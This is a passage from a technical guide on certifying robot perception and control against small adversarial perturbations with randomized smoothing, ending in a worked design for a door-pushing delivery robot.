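| Projected light that brightens a quarter of the image by 25 grey levels | 19 |

An ℓ2 certificate at σ = 0.25 gives no protection against any of these changes, though none is certain to fool a smoothed model. Projected light varies slowly, and noise-trained models handle slow variation worst. Cullen and colleagues add that such certificates usually don't cover rotating or shifting an object either. They warn that an operator who relies on a certificate may see no need for other security measures.

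A common method of certifying against patches classifies an image many times, each time showing only a narrow vertical strip, and takes a vote. On an image 224 pixels wide, a strip of 19 pixels has 224 possible positions if it can wrap around the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 of those strips. The attacker can therefore move at most 50 votes from the winning class to another, so a lead of more than 100 votes proves that no patch of that width can change the result. The method has no failure probability because it adds no random noise.

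A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and can skip the hidden ones, which reduces the time needed to process all 224 strips. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that this makes the method up to a hundred times faster than earlier versions and only two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet. For a robot whose most likely attacker would use a printed patch, this certificate is more relevant than an ℓ2 radius and could take less computation. It covers only a patch of limited size, so it doesn't cover light projected across most of the scene.

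## Using certificates in detection, control and a running robot

Besides certifying an image's label, smoothing can bound how far an attacker can shift an object's estimated position, show which pixels keep their class, and bound the success rate of a policy that steers a robot. These certificates take time to compute, so a designer has to choose which decisions need a certificate and what the robot does when it cannot get one.

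### Median smoothing for distances and boxes

PULP-Frontnet, the drone network from the first section, outputs coordinates, and noisy copies of an image rarely agree on an exact coordinate. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the vote with a median: the smoothed model returns the middle value of the outputs. The usual theorem applies to the yes-or-no question of whether the output is below some value y, and this leads to a guarantee for the median. For every perturbation shorter than ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the outputs on the received image:

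lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ).

For ε = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. Averages give weaker guarantees because a few extreme outputs can change an average a lot.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot runs it on 100 noisy copies of a frame. The sixth-smallest output lies at or below the 15.9th percentile, except with probability 0.0008. If the median is 2.0 metres and the sixth-smallest output is 1.6 metres, then the median for the original frame was at least 1.6 metres, provided any attack changed the frame by a perturbation shorter than σ. The robot can drive as if the obstacle were 1.6 metres away. A blurred or attacked frame usually widens the spread of the outputs, which lowers this bound, so the robot slows down instead of abstaining.

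Object detectors are harder to certify because they return a list of boxes whose length and order change with the noise. If one box disappears in some noisy copies, every later box moves up a place and the medians mix different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping the boxes by label and image region and sorting each group by position. They also put a denoiser in front of the detector, which had never been trained on noise. Without the denoiser, average precision (AP, a score for finding objects without false alarms) was about 20 points lower.

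The experiment used 2,000 samples per image, σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36 on 5,000 everyday photographs. A box counted as certified if its label could not change and, even in its worst possible position, the area it shared with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered.

| Detector | AP | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
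| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these certified scores are far below what real applications require. The detector's true robustness may be much higher, since their attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 lowered its recall by only 1.1%.

Certifying a single box takes ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each of its four coordinates and its label. If the bounds share a failure probability of 0.001, certifying a radius of 0.36 at σ = 0.25 takes at least 119 samples. The cucumber detector took 46 milliseconds per image on a Jetson. At that speed, 119 samples would take 5.5 seconds and 2,000 would take 92 seconds, unless batching reduced the time. If the relevant part of the image is known in advance, the robot should classify that fixed part instead, or estimate one distance.

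### Certificates for each pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "floor" or "person", to every pixel. Certifying the whole map as one answer fails because a single unstable pixel changes it. Certifying the pixels separately and reporting the smallest radius fails for the same reason.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) lets the model abstain on unstable pixels. The designer sets a threshold τ, and a pixel keeps its class only if a test shows that its top-class probability is above τ. The pixels that keep their class all share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 when τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

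The tests must also account for the number of pixels. A 1,024 × 2,048 image has 2.1 million pixels, so a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel would allow about 2,100 false certificates. The simplest correction divides 0.001 by the number of pixels. At τ = 0.75, this raises the minimum number of unanimous samples only from 25 to 75, because that minimum grows with the logarithm of the pixel count. The team preferred the Holm correction, which sorts the test results from strongest to weakest and applies a slightly looser threshold to each successive result.

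The experiments on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset used 10 samples to choose the classes and 100 to test them. Shrinking an image before segmentation averages away some of the noise.

| Image scale | σ | Radius | Pixels certified with the right class | Abstained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 s |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 76 s |
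| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 s |

The times are for an RTX 2080 Ti, which took 0.52 seconds to run the network once. About 30 of the 93 seconds were spent calculating test results. A robot could avoid these calculations by storing the results in a table, since 100 samples can produce only 101 different counts.

The 88% is nine points below the 97% of an ordinary network, but the loss is larger on some classes. A score that gives every class equal weight fell from 0.81 to 0.59. Road and buildings fill most of a street scene, so a robot's designer should check the results for people separately.

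The model abstains mostly where two classes meet. A wheeled robot can treat pixels where the model abstains as obstacles and drive only where the certified class is "floor". It can also limit the calculation to a coarse grid over the path ahead. For 400 cells at τ = 0.75, 45 unanimous samples are enough. Merging "person", "chair" and "box" into "obstacle" would make the votes more consistent. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) develops this idea with levels of coarser classes. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) adds a denoiser instead.

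Fischer and colleagues also certified part labels for the points of 3D objects, each made of 2,048 points. With 1,000 samples, σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the model certified the correct label for 62% of points. This rose to 78% when the model also received the direction the surface faced at each point. The second result holds only if an attacker leaves those directions unchanged, because the team added noise only to the positions.

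### Certifying each action of a policy

A policy is the network that chooses a robot's next action. Reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding good outcomes. Often the network learns to estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking that action, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions by averaging the Q-values over m noisy copies of the input. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the action stays the same within the radius

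R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

To allow for sampling error, the method first lowers q₁ and raises q₂ by √(ln(1/α)/2m). With 100 samples and α = 0.001, each adjustment is 0.19, so the best action must lead by more than 0.37 of the whole range. Good and mediocre actions often have similar Q-values, because a robot can correct most small mistakes a moment later.

A robot that can take only a few samples should therefore use a policy that chooses actions by majority vote. If the average Q-values of the top two actions are 0.6 and 0.4, the Q-value method certifies a radius of only 0.10σ with 1,000 samples. If the same action ranked first in all 1,000 noisy copies, voting would certify 2.46σ, because it counts only which action ranks first in each copy, not by how much.

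Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods, mainly on the video games Pong and Freeway. In Freeway, the certified radii of the most robust policies grew with σ up to the highest value shown, 1.0, while in Pong a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 suited most policies. The radii in Pong also varied with the ball's position. A robot's policy may likewise be more vulnerable at some moments, and a designer can look for these in recorded runs before deciding when to certify. In this method, the policy takes its best action even without a certificate, but a robot that can stop safely should be able to abstain.

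Lütjens, Everett and How calculate, without sampling, the lowest Q-value that each action could have under any allowed change to the input, and their policy takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If "forward" could be worth between 2 and 9 and "turn" between 4 and 6, the robot turns. With interval bounds, the calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, which is practical on almost any robot computer if the network is small. However, Wu and colleagues describe the method as suitable only for inputs with few values, such as positions and speeds. The bounds also apply only to the network's estimates, so they do not guarantee the reward the robot actually gets.

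### Certifying the total reward

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of a whole episode and let individual actions change. The policy adds Gaussian noise to each observation and runs once, so the robot needs no extra runs of the network. If the robot succeeds with probability at least p without an attack, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

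Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where B is the ℓ2 norm of all the attacker's changes over the episode taken together. The proof covers attackers who watch the robot and adapt each change to what it has done so far. It shows that the worst case is no worse than an attacker who spends the whole of B on the first observation.

The designer measures p beforehand by running many episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each test and a 95% confidence level. If all 10,000 succeed, p is at least 99.97%, and the success rate stays above 90% for any B below 2.15σ. If the designer runs only 100 episodes, which is more realistic for a physical robot, and all succeed, B must stay below 0.61σ for the same guarantee. Simulated episodes are easier to run, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator rather than the robot.

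In Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, and in a single round of Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an unprotected policy got under attack. The guarantee was useless in a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player scores 21 goals. The proof assumes that one change by the attacker can ruin everything that follows, but in a long game it ruins at most a round or so. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to search directly for the lower bound on the reward.

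When a policy used several recent frames in these experiments, the attacker could change each frame only once, on arrival, and the frame kept the same noise for as long as the policy used it. A robot running such a policy should therefore store the noisy frames and not add new noise to old ones.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Seferis and colleagues treat the commands as classes and take the most common one. The model's output may contain a typo, so a second program may have to match it to the list of commands. They prove that when there are two possible answers, the certificate still holds despite this program's mistakes if its error rate is below one half.

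Designers can avoid that assumption by treating the second program as part of the base model. Each vote is then for a command that the robot would execute, and the ordinary theorem applies even if the program makes mistakes.

Speed is the larger problem. The π0.5 model took 310 milliseconds to compute one movement on a Jetson Orin, so the 40 samples needed to certify a radius of 1σ would take about 12 seconds without batching. At that speed, a robot could certify only an occasional command, such as opening its gripper over a fragile object. Models that output continuous movements would need median smoothing for every joint.

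There is little evidence from physical robots. Seferis and colleagues did not control a robot, and the tests on a real robot arm in the previous section included no certificates.

### Why certified frames do not make a certified trajectory

If every frame on a route has a certified radius of at least 0.1 and an attacker changes each frame by less than that, no action changes and the robot follows its usual route. This guarantee fails if even one frame lacks a certificate, because the attacker may change the action there and send the robot off its usual route, where nobody has certified any frames. If each frame independently had a 99% chance of being certified, only 5% of ten-second drives at 30 frames a second would have every frame certified.

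Wu and colleagues handle uncertified steps by following every action that an attacker could cause. Two possible actions at each of 20 such steps already produce about a million routes. The search also requires an environment that always responds to an action in the same way, which is possible in a game but not on a real floor.

A certificate for a whole drive has to cover the combined change to all its frames. Changes of size ε on each of H frames have a combined norm of ε√H, so an attacker who changes each of the 300 frames in ten seconds by 0.1 makes a total change of 1.73. For σ = 0.5 and a 99% success rate without attack, the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a success rate of 98% if the attacker changes one frame, 13% for all 300, and practically nothing for every frame in an hour.

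A robot that computes certificates while driving can have a weaker guarantee if it moves only when the received frame's certified radius is large enough, and otherwise does something safe, such as stopping. Unless a certificate is false, the clean frame would have given the same prediction that led the robot to move. An attacker can still change the route by forcing stops, so the designer has to show that the robot is safe wherever it stops.

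### False certificates over a mission

At 30 frames a second, a robot processes 108,000 frames an hour. With α = 0.001 for each frame, up to 108 certificates an hour could be false on average. To keep the chance of any false certificate in an hour below 1%, the designer has to divide 0.01 by 108,000, which gives α = 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ for each frame. This division is valid even if the failures are related. The table shows the largest radius when all samples agree.

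| Samples per frame | α = 0.001 for each frame | 1% for the whole hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ | none |
| 36 | 0.94σ | 0.35σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.04σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.14σ |

The stricter limit reduces the radius only slightly with 1,000 samples, but by almost two thirds with 36, the number a Jetson can draw in one frame with ResNet-110. The Holm correction does not help here because it requires sorting all the results, and the robot has to act on the first frame before the last one arrives.

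A robot will rarely approach the ceiling of 108. When 36 samples agree, the procedure sets a lower bound of 0.825 on the top-class probability. The certificate can be false only if the true probability is below that bound, so a clear frame with a probability of 0.95 cannot get a false one. However, an attacker may create borderline frames.

Waiting for several frames recovers most of the radius. Suppose the robot acts only when three frames in a row have certificates for the same class, each computed with fresh noise. The chance that all three are false is at most α³, so α can be 0.0045 while the hourly chance of acting on three false certificates stays below 1%. With 36 unanimous samples per frame, the largest radius is 1.08σ. If at least one of the three certificates is true, an attacker within the radius cannot have changed the class in that frame. Waiting for three frames delays the robot's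 action by a tenth of a second.

Certifying fewer decisions is simpler still. A robot that certifies 50 decisions an hour can use α = 0.0002 and keep the same 1% limit.

### A worked design: a robot that pushes doors open

The example is a wheeled delivery robot with a Jetson Orin Nano. It pushes through 50 swing doors an hour during an eight-hour shift. The number of doors and the time limits are assumptions; the sampling speeds are those given earlier for ResNet-110.

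A range sensor can stop the robot before it hits anything, so ordinary driving does not depend on the camera. At a door, however, the robot has to touch what is in front of it, and the range sensor cannot tell a door from a person. The only label that needs a certificate is therefore "closed door with nobody in front of it". Labels that affect only the choice of route can come from a single run of the network.

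The robot stops one metre from each door, at a position stored in its map. It always takes the same 128 × 128 pixel region of the camera image and averages it down to 32 × 32. If a detector chose the region instead, an attacker could move it, and the certificate would cover only the classification of whatever was inside.

The robot may test two frames at each door and ask a server for a third test, so a shift of 400 doors can involve up to 1,200 tests. Limiting the chance of any false certificate during the shift to 1% gives each test a failure probability α of 0.01/1,200, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁶.

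With σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25, the robot needs to show that the top class has a probability above 0.841. A test with 500 samples succeeds if at most 45 disagree with that class, so a frame on which 95% of noisy copies agree will nearly always pass. The robot knows which class to test beforehand, so it needs no samples to choose a candidate. The 500 samples take 0.46 seconds on an idle Jetson, or 0.92 seconds if other software uses half of it.

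A radius of 0.25 covers a change of 1.15 grey levels to every value in the small image. Averaging each 4 × 4 block shrinks the norm of a change by at least a factor of four, so the same certificate covers any change to the original region with a norm below 1.0, but it does not cover a sticker on the door.

At each door, the robot does the following.

1. Stop, store one frame and test it with 500 new noise patterns.
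2. If at least 455 samples return "closed door", push slowly, provided that the range sensor has seen no movement ahead since the camera took the frame.
3. Otherwise, move a little, take a new frame and repeat the test once.
4. If the second test also fails, send the small image to the server.
5. If the server's test fails, or no answer arrives within two seconds, take another route or call a person.

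The check for movement matters because the certificate applies to a frame that is up to three seconds old by the time the robot acts, and a person can walk a metre in less than a second.

### Abstentions and the server

Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently provides. A failed test justifies waiting, whatever its cause, but a passed test helps only if the designer has reason to think attackers will stay within the certified radius.

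An attacker who can force abstentions can delay the robot at every door. The designer should therefore know the normal abstention rate and have the robot report unusual rates. If 20% of doors normally fail the first test, seven failures at ten doors would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The cause could be dirt on the lens, a failed lamp or an attack.

The server helps with borderline frames. If 87% of noisy copies would agree, the frame exceeds the required 84.1%, but a test with 500 samples will almost never confirm it. A test with 10,000 samples almost always will, and an A100 can draw that many in about one second. Sending every frame would gain little, because most frames pass or fail clearly with 500 samples.

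The robot should send the 3,072 bytes of the small image without lossy compression, because compression could enlarge an attacker's change. The robot also needs proof that the answer came from its own server and concerns the image it sent. A digital signature over the image and the result can provide this proof. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can learn from certificates where successful perturbations may lie, so the robot should use an encrypted connection and not display its certified radii.

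### Measuring latency, power and heat

Measurements cannot establish the worst-case time for a test. If 10,000 timed tests all finish within 1.2 seconds, the designer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.07% of tests under the same conditions take longer. The robot therefore also needs a timer that treats a late result as a failed test. The timed tests should run from the frame's arrival to the motor command, including noise generation. They should take place while the mapping and planning software is busy and the computer is hot.

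The designer should repeat the whole-board power measurement described earlier over a simulated shift. The 500 samples for each test use about 7 joules at 15 watts, so one test at each of 400 doors uses 2.8 kilojoules, or 4% of the 20-watt-hour battery assumed earlier. Continuous smoothing would draw the 11 extra watts estimated earlier and use more than four such batteries in eight hours.

Short bursts of work heat the computer less than continuous smoothing, but the robot still needs the mission-length thermal test recommended earlier, at the highest temperature it will operate in. The test should include a period when every door fails, because an attacker can cause this and these failures at least double the work.

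The designer also has to measure ordinary mistakes, which certificates don't prevent. The most important test images show people, glass walls and open doorways. If none of 3,000 such images, each from a different scene, passes as "closed door", the error rate in similar scenes is below 0.23% with 99.9% confidence. The robot has three chances to make this mistake at each door, two from camera frames and one from the server test, so the images should go through the full procedure.

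### Adversarial training and runtime monitors

A designer could instead rely on adversarial training or a runtime monitor, which is a separate system that checks the robot's behaviour while it operates. For the door robot, the simplest monitor is a force sensor that stops the motors when the robot meets more resistance than a door would produce.

| Protection | Extra work per decision | Covers | Does not cover |
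|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | none | attacks like those used in training, often but without proof | new attacks, ordinary mistakes |
| Certificate before pushing | about 500 runs of the network | every change within the radius | stickers, ordinary mistakes |
| Force sensor | almost none | harm from hard contact, whatever caused it | a light push against a person |

Adversarial training is a sensible starting point when the robot has no time for sampling. However, it does not flag doubtful frames, so the robot cannot tell when to stop and look again. It also does not necessarily produce good certificates. Wu and colleagues found that, in Freeway, increasing σ barely improved the certified radii of an adversarially trained policy, while RadialRL, which trains against a calculated worst case, had the largest radii at every noise level.

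The force sensor should come first in this design, because it limits the harm from stickers, fog and ordinary errors as well as from small perturbations. Monitors that check the camera image for attacks protect less well, because an attacker can design a change that fools both the monitor and the classifier.

The certificate prevents some contacts that the force sensor would only make gentler, but how useful this is depends on who might attack. Someone who controls the connection between the camera and the computer could replace the whole image, and would have no reason to keep changes within 1.15 grey levels except to avoid notice. If the designer cannot name an attacker who is limited to such small changes, the computing time is better used for a second range sensor or a more accurate classifier.
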